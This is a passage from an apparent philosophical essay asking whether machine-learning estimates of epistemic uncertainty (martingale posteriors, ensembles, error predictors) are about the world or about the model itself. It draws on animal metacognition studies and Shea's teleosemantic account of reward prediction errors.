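The same person could also simulate the missing tosses. They draw the first one with probability 11/12 of heads. The probability of heads on the next toss rises to 12/13 if the first lands heads and falls to 11/13 if it lands tails. After many thousands of simulated tosses, the share of heads settles at a value that differs each time the person starts again from the ten real tosses. In about 31% of runs it settles below 0.9, which is also the posterior probability that α is below 0.9. Someone who knows that the coin is fair has nothing to update, so all their runs settle at one half.

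Simulated series can also guide a choice. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares a fair coin A with a coin B whose behavior is fully revealed by one toss, such as one with two heads or two tails. Each coin has a one-half probability of landing heads on the next toss, but simulated series for A settle at half heads, while those for B are all heads or all tails. A gambler who wants as many heads as possible should toss B first, keep tossing it if it lands heads, and switch to A if it lands tails.

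### The martingale posterior

Fong and colleagues turned the idea into a general method that needs no prior over parameters. It requires only a rule for predicting the next observation from those so far, and it works as follows:

1. Use the real data to predict the next observation, and draw a simulated observation from that prediction.
2. Add the simulated observation to the data, update the prediction, and draw again.
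3. Continue until the quantity of interest, such as an average, has effectively stopped changing, and record its value.
4. Return to the real data and repeat the whole procedure many times.

The spread of the recorded values approximates the martingale posterior:

Π<sub>∞</sub>(θ<sub>∞</sub> ∈ *A* | *y*<sub>1:*n*</sub>) = ∫ **1**{θ(*F*<sub>∞</sub>) ∈ *A*} dΠ(*F*<sub>∞</sub> | *y*<sub>1:*n*</sub>)

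*F*<sub>∞</sub> is the distribution of the completed data, real and simulated together, and θ(*F*<sub>∞</sub>) is the quantity calculated from it. The bracket is 1 if that quantity lies in the range *A* and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore gives the probability that the quantity calculated from the completed data lies in *A*.

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value. Fong and colleagues require predictions to form a martingale so that the simulated data do not shift the estimate on average. The coin example meets this requirement, since the expected next probability is (11/12)(12/13) + (1/12)(11/13) = 11/12. The condition also guarantees that the predictions converge. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that if the prediction rule comes from a prior and Bayes' rule, then under fairly general conditions the recorded values follow the usual posterior.

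Fong and colleagues demonstrate this with ten observations from a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. With a prior centered on 0, the posterior for the mean is centered on 1.84, with variance 1/11. They repeatedly simulated 1,000 further observations, and the final estimates of the mean had almost exactly this distribution. The prediction for a single new observation has variance 1 + 1/11. The 1 comes from noise, which averages out over a long series, leaving the 1/11. Mittal and colleagues use a similar calculation to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

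With a finite population, the missing data are just the values nobody has collected yet. If a pollster has questioned 100 of a town's 1,000 voters, uncertainty about the town's vote is uncertainty about the other 900 answers. The pollster could remove it by counting the ballots, but not by studying the poll's spreadsheet.

For the general case, Fong and colleagues define the quantity of interest as the value with the lowest expected penalty under the true distribution of the data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman define their perfect predictor in the same way, and neither definition refers to anything inside the learner.

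The method also works with a single trained network. TabPFN is a network trained on many synthetic tables. Given a new table and a question about a further row, it returns a predictive distribution without changing its weights. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025) points out that such networks give no measure of uncertainty about quantities such as an average, and supplies one by simulating further data. *TabMGP* (2025) also builds a martingale posterior on TabPFN, and *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation* (2026) applies the approach to sorting data into groups.

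In applications to TabPFN, the weights stay fixed and all the spread comes from rows that nobody has observed yet. This challenges the view that epistemic uncertainty is by nature uncertainty about weights. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) gives the example of a system that questions a patient about their mental health. The system can estimate how uncertain it should be about the patient's condition by simulating answers to questions it has not asked.

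On this view, the spread of the simulated rows is about the world even though the rows come from the network's own predictions, just as a farmer who imagines next month's weather from existing beliefs is still imagining weather. Relying on existing beliefs matters more for the accuracy of the estimates than for what they are about. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that its measure of reducible uncertainty is closely related to the martingale posterior. The paper also finds that with few observations the disagreement term can be a poor estimate of how far uncertainty will eventually fall, because the model simulates future data badly. This happened even in very simple models that would have converged to the truth with unlimited data. Mittal and colleagues add that several network designs meant to guarantee exchangeability do not, so de Finetti's theorem does not strictly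 apply to them.

The width of the posterior is a harder problem for this view, because developers usually want it as a number and a width seems to describe the believer. Defenders can compare it to the 60% confidence in the belief about the two lines, which did not make that belief about the believer. This seems right while the width remains part of a belief about tosses or patients. It is less convincing once a program has extracted a figure such as 0.218 bits and passed it on alone, because nothing in the figure refers to patients.

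### Disagreement that comes from random starts

Deep ensembles fit the view less well than Bayesian networks do. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes their epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among their members caused by random initial weights, and those weights are part of the training process.

Resampling the training data is one way to isolate the effect. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) trains one ensemble on the full dataset and another on each of several resampled versions. Differences within an ensemble come from the training procedure, and differences between ensembles come from the data. *Position* (2025), which argues that existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete, separates the two sources similarly on a taxi dataset. The deep ensemble mainly captured the variation from training and largely missed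 the variation from the limited sample. Its estimate was below the combined variation for about 80% of predictions.

However, a disagreement need not be about what caused it. Two doctors who differ over a diagnosis because they trained at different hospitals still disagree about the patient. *Bayesian RG Flow in Neural Network Field Theories* (2024) offers a more specific defense, in which the distribution of starting weights acts as a Bayesian prior. The untrained networks are then a sample of the functions the developer is willing to consider, and training moves them toward functions that fit the data. Where the trained networks still disagree, the data have not settled the answer.

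This defense succeeds only to the extent that training resembles Bayesian updating. Some of the variation between runs may arise because training stopped in slightly different places, even though the data had already settled the question. A defender of the world-directed view has to call that part of the disagreement an error, along with the failure to reflect how small the sample is. This position is consistent, but it makes the view more plausible as an account of what developers want an ensemble to estimate than of what its disagreement measures.

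### Declining a hard trial

Psychologists have had a similar argument about monkeys. In a common experiment, a macaque has to pick the longer of two lines or judge how densely dots fill a pattern. It gets a reward for a correct choice and a short wait for a wrong one. It can also touch a third symbol to skip to the next trial. Most macaques skip more often as the comparison gets harder, much as a classifier with selective prediction declines its most uncertain cases. Some psychologists conclude that the monkeys are aware of their own uncertainty.

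In Carruthers and Williams's risk account, the monkey anticipates what each action will lead to. On a hard trial, neither line looks likely to bring a reward, so skipping seems better. This requires the monkey to represent its options and their likely results, but not its own state of mind. People who take the same test often explain that they skipped because they felt unsure. Carruthers and Williams reply that people readily interpret their own behavior afterwards, and that uncertainty could have caused the choice without the person being aware of it.

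Capuchin monkeys once seemed to count against this account. In *Metacognition is prior*, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2009) pointed out that capuchins easily learned a separate response for patterns of medium density but almost never used a matching response that let them skip a trial when uncertain. If skipping were an ordinary choice about the outside world, capuchins should have managed it too. Carruthers and Ritchie suggested in 2012 that capuchins might just be less sensitive to risk, and so have little reason to skip when a guess between two options succeeds half the time. In a later experiment with six options, where a guess succeeded less than 20% of the time, the capuchins began to skip the harder trials.

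Carruthers and Williams treat tests of memory in the same way. Macaques are more likely to skip a test after a long delay, when they may have forgotten the picture they need to match. On their account, a monkey can do this well if its behavior depends on whether it has the memory, without monitoring its memory. Likewise, an animal searching for hidden food may be in a state whose content is the question of where the food is. The animal is in this state because it doesn't know where the food is, but the state does not represent that ignorance. An active-learning algorithm that requests labels for inputs on which its ensemble's predictions differ could also be acting on its ignorance without representing it.

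These arguments rest on the principle that a process can operate at a higher level than another, or control it, without being about it. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers separates executive processes, which monitor and control other processes, from metarepresentational ones, which represent them. Attention is clearly executive. It controls perception, but as Carruthers and Williams remark, nobody thinks that attention is about perception. The brain also checks sights and sounds outside the focus of attention for relevance. It assesses the thing seen or heard, such as a sudden movement, and not the state of seeing or hearing it.

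Some psychologists prefer a weaker notion of metacognition that doesn't require explicit concepts. Carruthers and Williams answer that even a vague awareness of one's own state has to represent that state. Someone who sees a dark shape in the forest and thinks "that might be dangerous" can be thinking about a bear without recognizing it as one.

The principle applies to the routine that compares the members of an ensemble. The routine works on the networks' outputs, which are probabilities that a patient has a disease. Working on those outputs does not by itself make the routine's result about the networks, although the result could still be about them for some other reason.

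### Skipping and confidence in autistic adults

Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and colleagues (2019) tested the risk account on people in *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading*. They compared 21 autistic adults with 22 neurotypical adults of similar age, sex and IQ. Autistic people tend to have more difficulty with mindreading, the ability to work out what others think and feel, and Carruthers holds that people use the same ability to know their own minds. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, he had already predicted that autistic people would judge their own uncertainty less accurately but would still skip hard trials sensibly.

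Each participant did two tasks with 60 scored trials. In the implicit task, they had three seconds to click the longer of two lines or the patch with more dots. They won 10 pence for a right answer, lost 10 pence for a wrong one, and could click a red arrow to skip the trial at no cost. The researchers measured how much harder the skipped trials were than the others.

In the explicit task nobody could skip, and after each choice the participant answered yes or no to the question "Are you confident?" Confident answers won or lost 10 pence, and the others won and lost nothing. The researchers scored how well confidence matched accuracy with the formula

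*G* = (*ad* − *bc*)/(*ad* + *bc*)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of confident judgments after right and wrong answers, and *c* and *d* are the numbers of unconfident judgments after right and wrong answers. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

The results are what the risk account predicts. In both groups, the trials people skipped were harder than the ones they attempted, and the difference between the groups was small and not statistically significant, at 0.31 standard deviations. In the explicit task, autistic participants' confidence matched their accuracy significantly less well than the other group's did, by 0.67 standard deviations, although they judged the lines and dots about as accurately. Across all participants, the correlation between scores on the two tasks was only 0.12. Scores on mindreading tests accounted for about 14% of the variation in the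 explicit scores and less than 1% of the variation in skipping.

The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. With 43 participants, a measured correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true one as high as about 0.4. Participants also skipped rarely, on average about four trials out of 60 in the autistic group and eight in the other. Scores based on so few trials are noisy, which makes a correlation harder to detect. The payments may partly explain why participants skipped so rarely, since a blind guess was as likely to win 10 pence as to lose it and so paid the same on average as skipping.

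A second study, *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2020), gives the result better support. It found the same contrast between the two tasks in autistic children and adolescents. In neurotypical adults, doing a mindreading task at the same time made explicit judgments less accurate but did not affect skipping.

The 2019 study claims only that skipping hard trials is not enough to demonstrate metacognition in monkeys, not that monkeys lack it. Carruthers and Williams also concede that there could be two kinds of metacognition, one of which has nothing to do with mindreading. The experiments justify the same caution about machines. A classifier's refusal to answer its hardest cases does not show that it represents its own ignorance.

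### The gatekeeper

Carruthers suggested that some species have a gatekeeping mechanism for conflicting plans. When two plans are too close in strength, it stops the animal from acting on whichever is stronger at that moment and starts a search for more information. Couchman, J. David Smith and colleagues, who ran many of the monkey experiments, reply that this mechanism already meets the definition of a second-order process, because it assesses whether the results of first-order thinking can produce a correct response and changes the animal's strategy if they cannot. On their reading, this makes it a form of metacognition, which Carruthers denied the animals had.

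The reply depends on what "assess" means. A gatekeeper that only reacts to a small gap between two strengths need not represent the plans at all. If it represents a plan as likely to be mistaken, then it is about the animal's own thinking. Both mechanisms could produce the same skipping. *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* (2010), a later paper on macaques from the same group, cautiously concludes that their uncertainty responses could reflect higher-level monitoring without full self-awareness. In *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious* (2019), the philosopher Gary Comstock rejects the gatekeeper as an account of metacognition because he objects to separating metacognition from consciousness.

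A medical system has a gatekeeper in Carruthers's sense if it measures the disagreement in its ensemble and orders another test when the disagreement is high. Such a system would be metacognitive under Couchman and colleagues' definition but not under Carruthers and Williams's. The two sides could agree completely on how the program works and still disagree about whether it is metacognitive, so their dispute is about what gives a signal its content. On Nicholas Shea's theory, for example, a signal's content depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it.

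## The view that the estimates are about the model's own ignorance

On the self-directed view, a high estimate of epistemic uncertainty means that training has not prepared the model for the input. Many researchers write as if they take this for granted. *A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning* describes a general expectation that machine learning systems should know that they don't know. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, trace the same idea to Socrates and want AI systems to "explicitly represent model ignorance". They say the main source of uncertainty in AI is a shortage of good training data, and they call this uncertainty epistemic because it concerns "the model itself". According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, researchers typically associate epistemic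 uncertainty with a model's "internal information state", and Hüllermeier and Waegeman's definition mentions the agent's epistemic state.

These phrases are weak evidence for the self-directed view, because the examples given with them often fit the world-directed view equally well. Manchingal and colleagues ask for the chance of drawing the ace of spades. It is 1/52 for a standard deck, but an unknown deck may have jokers, duplicates or missing cards, and each card drawn reduces the uncertainty, which seems to be about the deck. The self-directed view therefore needs an argument, and the most natural one starts from the fact that different models give different estimates for the same input.

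### Two networks and one photograph

Suppose a developer trains one Bayesian network on thousands of photographs of birds and another mostly on photographs of vehicles, then gives both the same photograph of a heron. The bird network's estimate of epistemic uncertainty is low, and the vehicle network's is high. Neither estimate seems mistaken, since the bird network has learned a lot about herons and the vehicle network very little. If both estimates were about the heron, they would contradict each other, as two different estimates of its weight would. They appear to be compatible, so they seem to be about different things, and the obvious candidates are the two networks.

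Estimates of noise behave differently. If the photograph is so blurred that nobody could tell a heron from a crane, two networks that report different amounts of noise cannot both be right. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, express the contrast with a formula. Let *R*(*p*, *q*) be the expected penalty for predicting *q* when the true probabilities are *p*. Then

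*R*(*p*, *q*) = *R*(*p*, *p*) + [*R*(*p*, *q*) − *R*(*p*, *p*)]

*R*(*p*, *p*) is the penalty that even a perfect forecast would incur. It depends only on the process that generates the data, so changing the model does not change it. The bracket is the excess risk, which depends on the model, its training data and the training procedure.

For example, suppose 90% of photographs like this one show herons. Under the log penalty, which is −log₂ of the probability given to the correct answer, a perfect forecast has an expected penalty of 0.469 bits. The excess risk is 0.016 bits for the bird network if it predicts "heron" with probability 0.85, and 0.531 bits for the vehicle network if it predicts "heron" with probability 0.5. The two excess risks differ although the photograph and the true probability are the same.

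### Two people and the same rain

Defenders of the world-directed view can reply that ordinary degrees of belief vary in the same way. Someone who has watched the barometer fall might be 90% confident of rain, while someone who hasn't looked is 50% confident. Their beliefs differ because their evidence differs, and both may be reasonable, but neither belief is about the person who holds it.

Verma, in *A Relativistic Perspective of Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, makes the reply more precise by interpreting probabilities as prices. A 0.7 forecast of rain is a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. Two people with different information may price the same ticket differently. In Verma's example, it rains on 80% of summer days and 20% of winter days. A forecaster who announces 50% every day is right on average over the year. A gambler who ignores the seasons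 cannot make steady money betting against these forecasts, but one who knows the season can. On a summer day, forecasts of 50% and 80% can therefore both be well calibrated relative to different information, even though both are about the same rain.

The argument from variation relies on an ambiguity in "both can be right". Two estimates that give different values must be about different quantities if both are true, but they can both be reasonable, or both calibrated, and still be about the same quantity. The argument therefore works only if an estimate of epistemic uncertainty is a claim about a quantity that differs between the two networks. Excess risk is such a quantity, but the spread of a posterior is not obviously a claim about excess risk.

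For an ideal Bayesian model, however, the usual measures do estimate excess risk. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, call it regret and point out that the disagreement term equals the model's own expected regret under the log penalty. In the earlier five-member ensemble, the members put a patient's probability of disease at 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8, and the ensemble answered with their average, 0.6. If the member that gave 0.9 is right, the expected penalty for answering 0.6 is 0.326 bits higher than for the best possible answer. If one of the others is right, the difference is 0.483, 0.031, 0.117 or 0.132 bits, in the order listed. The average of these five differences is 0.218 bits, which equals the disagreement that the entropy formula gave.

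This is a much better argument for the self-directed view than the variation alone. The figure of 0.218 bits seemed to have lost its connection to patients once a program had extracted it, and it can be described exactly as the expected loss due to the ensemble's own ignorance.

The self-directed view is clearest when it takes ignorance to mean regret, but researchers do not always use the word that way. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods on datasets such as CIFAR-10H, in which many people labelled each photograph, so the share of people choosing each label can stand in for the true probabilities. The methods that best identified the model's regret were often not the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs or choosing examples to label, and some methods ranked at the top on one test and at the bottom on another. The ideal score for detecting unfamiliar inputs compares how common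 an input is in two populations and does not depend on the model's predictions. Paplhám and colleagues advise researchers to name the decision an estimate is meant to support instead of relying on a general notion of model ignorance.

### Learning to predict the error

A developer can also estimate excess risk without an ensemble or a posterior. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, short for Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction, proposed the following method:

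1. Train the main model in the usual way.
2. Run it on examples kept out of training, and record its error on each one.
3. Train a second model to predict these errors.
4. For a new input, subtract an estimate of the noise from the predicted error.

With *e*(*x*) for the predicted error and *a*(*x*) for the estimated noise, the epistemic uncertainty is

*u*(*x*) = *e*(*x*) − *a*(*x*)

The examples in step 2 must be new to the main model, because its errors on the training data are usually too small.

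Suppose the main model forecasts tomorrow's temperature. For today's weather readings, the second model predicts a squared error of 4. Temperatures after days with such readings vary with a variance of 1, so the excess is 4 − 1 = 3. Under squared error, this number has a simple meaning. If *f*(*x*) is the forecast, *μ*(*x*) is the true average temperature after such days and *σ*²(*x*) is the variance, then

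expected squared error = *σ*²(*x*) + (*f*(*x*) − *μ*(*x*))²

An excess of 3 means the forecast is √3, or about 1.7 degrees, away from the true average. Better training could remove that gap, while the remaining error of 1 comes from the weather.

The subtraction is only as accurate as the estimate of the noise. In some tasks there is no noise, so *a*(*x*) is zero. In others, researchers can measure the outcome several times for the same input, as biologists do when they repeat an assay. When neither applies, Lahlou and colleagues suggest setting *a*(*x*) to zero and treating the result as a cautious upper estimate. In the temperature case, this would give an estimate of 4 for the model's ignorance, but a quarter of that would be noise in the weather.

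Direct error prediction can detect mistakes that an ensemble misses. If every member of an ensemble forecasts 1.7 degrees too high, their disagreement is zero, but a second model that has learned from the ensemble's errors can still predict an excess risk of 3. For a single fixed network, the disagreement term is always zero, however large the excess risk, because there are no other members to compare it with.

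Some researchers object to equating excess risk with epistemic uncertainty, which is usually defined as reducible. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) points out that the excess can never fall to zero if the hypothesis space does not contain the best possible predictor. The straight line fitted to curved data is one such case. Lahlou and colleagues respond that the range of functions a neural network can reach in training depends partly on the data, so more examples can reduce this part of the excess too. The objection does not seriously weaken the self-directed view, because an error that no amount of data will remove is still a shortcoming of the model, even if "ignorance" is an odd word for it.

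### Whether the error predictor is about the model

Direct error prediction looks like the clearest case of an estimate about the model itself. The second model learns from the main model's errors. If a developer replaced the main model with a better one, the correct value of *u*(*x*) would fall even though the weather had not changed. Lahlou and colleagues describe the components of the excess as "indicative of the epistemic state of the learner".

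The excess also depends on the weather, since it compares the forecast with the true average temperature. But a claim can depend on the world and still be about the model making it, just as "My watch is three minutes slow" depends on the actual time but is about the watch.

A more serious doubt is whether the second model only learns which inputs are hard. Its training data are inputs paired with numbers, and nothing marks the numbers as errors. It might learn that the numbers are large on foggy mornings, which could be a fact about fog rather than about the main model. A defender can answer that nothing inside a thermometer marks its readings as temperatures either, and that they are about temperature because of what causes them. Lahlou and colleagues' experiments give this answer some support. A list of hard inputs would not need to change as the main model learned, but the main model's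 errors on the same input did change, and the second model could not predict them reliably from the input alone. It also needed information about the state of the main model's training, such as how densely the training data covered the region around the input.

It is less clear that the estimate is about the *self*, because the second model predicts the main model's errors and not its own. An outside company with the forecasts and the thermometer readings could train the second model just as well, and its estimates would then be about somebody else's model. The estimate is self-directed only if both models belong to one system that produces the estimate and is also its subject. Some developers build them that way. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) discusses networks with two output layers, or heads, one for the answer and one for the expected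 error. The error head can use the internal features that the network computed for its answer. The image-segmentation model Segment Anything has a similar component, which scores the quality of the outlines the model draws around objects.

So the error predictor has the best claim to be about a model, seemingly because it learned from a record of actual errors. But any probability forecast also yields an estimate of its own expected error, without such a record. Whether the error predictor is about itself depends on whether we count it and the model as one system.

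### What a forecast of rain implies about the forecaster

A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain can work out the penalty to expect. Under the log penalty, rain will cost −log₂ 0.7 = 0.515 bits, and a dry day will cost −log₂ 0.3 = 1.737 bits. If the chance of rain really is 70%, the expected penalty is

0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.881 bits

This is also the entropy of the forecast. The measure of uncertainty about whether it will rain therefore equals the error the forecaster expects to make.

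*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proves a general version of this result. Let *q* be a forecast, *S*(*q*, *y*) the penalty if the outcome is *y*, and *p* the true probabilities. The forecaster would like to know the true expected penalty, E<sub>*y*∼*p*</sub>[*S*(*q*, *y*)], but does not know *p*. Suppose the forecaster has several hypotheses θ, each with its own outcome probabilities *p*<sub>θ</sub>, and that *q* is the average of the *p*<sub>θ</sub>, weighted by how probable each hypothesis is. If θ is right, the expected penalty is

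*L*(θ) = E<sub>*y*∼*p*<sub>θ</sub></sub>[*S*(*q*, *y*)]

The forecaster has to choose a single number η as an estimate of this penalty. A Bayes estimator is the choice with the lowest expected cost according to the forecaster's own beliefs. If the cost of a wrong estimate is (η − *L*(θ))², setting the derivative of its expected value to zero gives 2(η − E<sub>θ</sub>[*L*(θ)]) = 0, so the best choice is the average of *L*(θ):

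η\* = E<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>*y*∼*p*<sub>θ</sub></sub>[*S*(*q*, *y*)] = E<sub>*y*∼*q*</sub>[*S*(*q*, *y*)]

The last step holds because averaging the *p*<sub>θ</sub> over the hypotheses gives *q*. Under the log penalty, the right-hand side is the entropy of *q*.

For instance, the forecaster might think the true chance of rain is equally likely to be 90% or 50%, which gives a forecast of 70%. If the true chance is 90%, the expected penalty for announcing 70% is 0.637 bits. If the true chance is 50%, the expected penalty is 1.126 bits. The average is again 0.881 bits.

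By the same reasoning, the average entropy of the separate hypotheses estimates the noise. Here it is 0.734 bits, and subtracting it from 0.881 bits leaves 0.147 bits, which is both the disagreement term and the forecaster's expected regret. DEUP also subtracts noise from expected error, but it learns the expected error from past mistakes, while the Bayesian forecaster calculates it from current beliefs.

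The result holds only if the forecaster intends *q* as a direct approximation of the distribution that will supply the test cases, which is not true of every model. The loss for a wrong estimate must also be quadratic. If it were proportional to the absolute error, the best estimate would be the median of *L*(θ), not the mean. Even when both conditions hold, the estimate is the best only given the forecaster's own beliefs. If it rains on 40% of such days, the expected penalty is 1.248 bits, well above the estimate of 0.881. The paper therefore warns that a model's uncertainty alone does not show whether anyone should trust it.

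### Self-assessment by arithmetic

A model's predictive uncertainty therefore estimates the model's own error, but the same is true of any probability forecast, so the result supports the self-directed view less than it first appears to. A cardboard sign that reads "70% chance of rain" yields the same 0.881 bits. Gollakota and colleagues call this calculation the self-entropy predictor, and it needs only the forecast and a choice of penalty. Under a squared penalty the same sign yields 0.21, and other penalties give other numbers. If each of these numbers were part of what the sign is about, the sign would be about itself in endlessly many ways.

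Someone who holds the self-directed view could accept this, but the triviality worry would then extend from ensembles and Geiger counters to every probability. It seems much more plausible to deny that a state is about everything that can be derived from it. A person who believes that the train leaves at nine can work out that their belief is true if the train leaves at nine, but the original belief is about the train, not about beliefs.

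If a model forecasts a 50% chance of rain, its log penalty is exactly 1 bit whether or not it rains. In a desert where it rains one day in a hundred, that forecast is terrible, but the self-assessment derived from it, a penalty of 1 bit, is perfectly accurate. Gollakota and colleagues describe the same problem for the squared penalty, which is always 1/4 for a 50% forecast. Because the claim about rain can be wrong while the claim about the penalty is right, they are different claims, and a system that makes one does not automatically make the other.

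This weakens the argument from expected regret. The disagreement term equals the ensemble's expected regret, but that equality is also arithmetic, and it does not show that the term is about the ensemble. The argument from direct error prediction is stronger, because the predictor's numbers come from actual errors. But Gollakota and colleagues prove that an error predictor can do much better than the self-entropy predictor only if the main model is miscalibrated on some group of cases that the error predictor can identify. Verma's forecaster who announces 50% all year is miscalibrated in this sense on summer days.

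The proof shows that the largest miscalibration is at least half the best error predictor's advantage, measured as the reduction in its mean squared error. The largest miscalibration is also at most the square root of the advantage available to a slightly larger class of error predictors. In experiments on loan defaults and bank marketing, error predictors helped most with poorly calibrated methods such as naive Bayes, and hardly at all with logistic regression or random forests. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the result to classifiers that decline difficult cases, where the error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

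An error predictor can also succeed because it has more information about the world. In an example from Gollakota and colleagues, several hospitals pool their X-rays to train a diagnostic network. A hospital that later uses the network also has its patients' medical histories, which may help it predict the network's errors better than the network's own probabilities do. The improvement comes from knowing more about the patients, and the hospital could have used the same histories to improve the diagnosis.

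For yes-or-no questions, an error estimate can be converted back into a forecast. Suppose a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, and an error predictor predicts an average squared penalty of 0.25 instead of the 0.21 that the forecast implies. If *c* is the true chance of rain, the expected penalty is 0.09*c* + 0.49(1 − *c*), which equals 0.25 only if *c* is 0.6. Anyone who trusts the error predictor should therefore forecast 60%. Verma objects to such measures in general, arguing that an agent who could measure its distance from the truth would know the truth and should just state it. The objection is too strong for temperatures, since an excess of 3 doesn't show whether the forecast is too high or too low, but it is close to correct for rain. If an estimate were about everything that can be derived from it, the error estimate would be about rain, and the forecast would likewise be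 about the forecaster.

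## The view that it depends on how the system uses the estimate

Many things can be inferred from any number, so something has to determine which of them the number is about. On the third view, this depends on how the number is used. The number 38 on a slip of paper is a temperature to a nurse and a size to a shoe seller, and it is neither if nobody reads the slip. Likewise, a disagreement of 0.218 bits could be about patients, the networks or nothing, depending on what a person or program does with it.

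Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, explain a theory of this kind that goes back to the philosopher Ruth Millikan. A signal has content because one system, the sender, produces it and another, the receiver, acts on it. The sender and receiver must share a function, an effect for which natural selection, learning or a designer has favored them. The receiver cannot observe some state that matters to its success, so it acts on the signal instead. If acting on the signal works better than ignoring it, a relation between the signal and the state must explain why, and the signal is about that state.

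For example, people who leave a building when the smoke alarm sounds are safer than people who leave at random times, because there is usually a fire when it sounds. The alarm is therefore about fire, and it is false when burnt toast sets it off. A signal can also carry an instruction, in this case to leave.

### A signal that an estimate is too low

Nicholas Shea used a similar approach in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014) to argue that a very simple learning signal is about another representation. The signal comes from temporal-difference learning, a method that computer scientists devised for learning how much reward to expect. After each step, the learner calculates

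δ = *r* + *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

*V*(*s*) is the reward that the learner expected from situation *s* onward, *r* is the reward that has just arrived, and *V*(*s*′) is the reward that the learner expects from the new situation *s*′ onward. The sum *r* + *V*(*s*′) is a newer estimate of the same quantity as *V*(*s*). The difference δ is positive if *V*(*s*) was lower than the newer estimate and negative if it was higher. The learner then adds a fraction of δ to *V*(*s*).

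In an example from de Font Reaulx, a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese worth 1. At first the mouse expects nothing after the sound, so δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If the mouse corrects its estimate of the sound's value by half of δ each time, the estimate rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and δ shrinks toward zero. If the cheese then does not appear, δ is close to −1.

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave much like this. In experiments that Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported in 1997, these neurons fired in a burst when a monkey got fruit juice without warning. When a familiar cue came about a second before the juice, the neurons fired in a burst after the cue and did not respond to the juice. When the juice did not follow the cue, firing dropped at the moment the juice was due. The burst after the cue fits the formula too, because the cue brings no juice but raises *V*(*s*′) above *V*(*s*).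 A signal of pleasure would have followed the juice whether or not the monkey expected it.

Shea counts a signal as a metarepresentation, or a representation of a representation, if its correctness depends on the content of another representation. Saying that a sentence is false would qualify, but saying that it is in blue ink would not, because that concerns only the sentence's form. On Shea's account, the prediction error δ qualifies because it represents that the learner's estimate of a reward differs from the feedback, and by how much. It also has the directive content that the estimate should go up or down in proportion. The learner doesn't need a concept of an estimate for this, because the test depends only on the conditions under which the signal is correct.

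### Could the signal be about rewards alone?

Shea also considers deflationary readings, on which the signal has only ordinary content about the world. On one such reading, δ means that a reward was larger or smaller than the action usually brings. Suppose pressing a lever brings a reward of 5 on average, a rat expects only 2, and this press brings 5. Then δ is 3. If δ meant "3 more than usual", it would be false, since the reward was exactly the usual one, even though the rat is right to raise its estimate.

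The "more than usual" reading conflicts with Shea's principle that correct representation explains successful behavior and misrepresentation explains failure. On that reading, the rat succeeds by means of a false signal. If δ instead means that the rat's estimate is 3 below the feedback, the signal is true, and its truth explains why the correction helps.

A reading that gives δ less content is harder to rule out. Perhaps δ represents only that one amount, 5, is 3 more than another, 2, and the wiring sends the result to the right place. Defenders of Shea's account can reply that a comparison with 2 helps the rat, when a comparison with 4 would not, because 2 is what the rat currently expects. This is a good reason to mention the estimate when explaining the rat's success. It is less clear that the estimate must also be part of the signal's content, since the wiring could account for the link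 between the signal and the estimate.

Correlation alone cannot settle whether an uncertainty estimate is about the model itself. Some theories hold that a brain state represents whatever it correlates with best. In *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, Sebastián and Artiga argue that these theories cannot distinguish a state that represents another representation from one that represents an outside stimulus but is regularly caused by another representation. Both kinds of state correlate with the inner representation. Looking at how the system uses a state is one way to tell them apart.

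Egan argues more generally that the theory in Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* contains an unrecognized pragmatic element and leaves content with nothing to explain. A description of the circuit already explains why the rat's estimate goes up. On Shea's principle, however, content explains why raising the estimate was a success. The pragmatic element matters less for engineered systems than for brains, because a system's designers have usually decided what counts as success.

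### Other prediction errors

Pain and Mann extend Shea's argument to predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. In their example, a person wakes at night, mistakes a pile of clothes on a chair for an intruder and turns on the light. The input no longer matches what an intruder would produce, so error signals pass up through a hierarchy of models until the brain adopts the hypothesis that it is seeing an untidy chair.

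Pain and Mann acknowledge several differences from Shea's case. Neuroscientists have found reward prediction errors in the brain, whereas the hierarchy of models is still a hypothesis. The reward learner stores one expected value for each action and doesn't represent causes, while the hierarchy represents many causes and makes many kinds of prediction. An error signal in the hierarchy is therefore about one prediction, not the whole model that made it. They still think the argument applies because here too, the signal's correctly representing how far off a prediction was explains why the model's next predictions improve.

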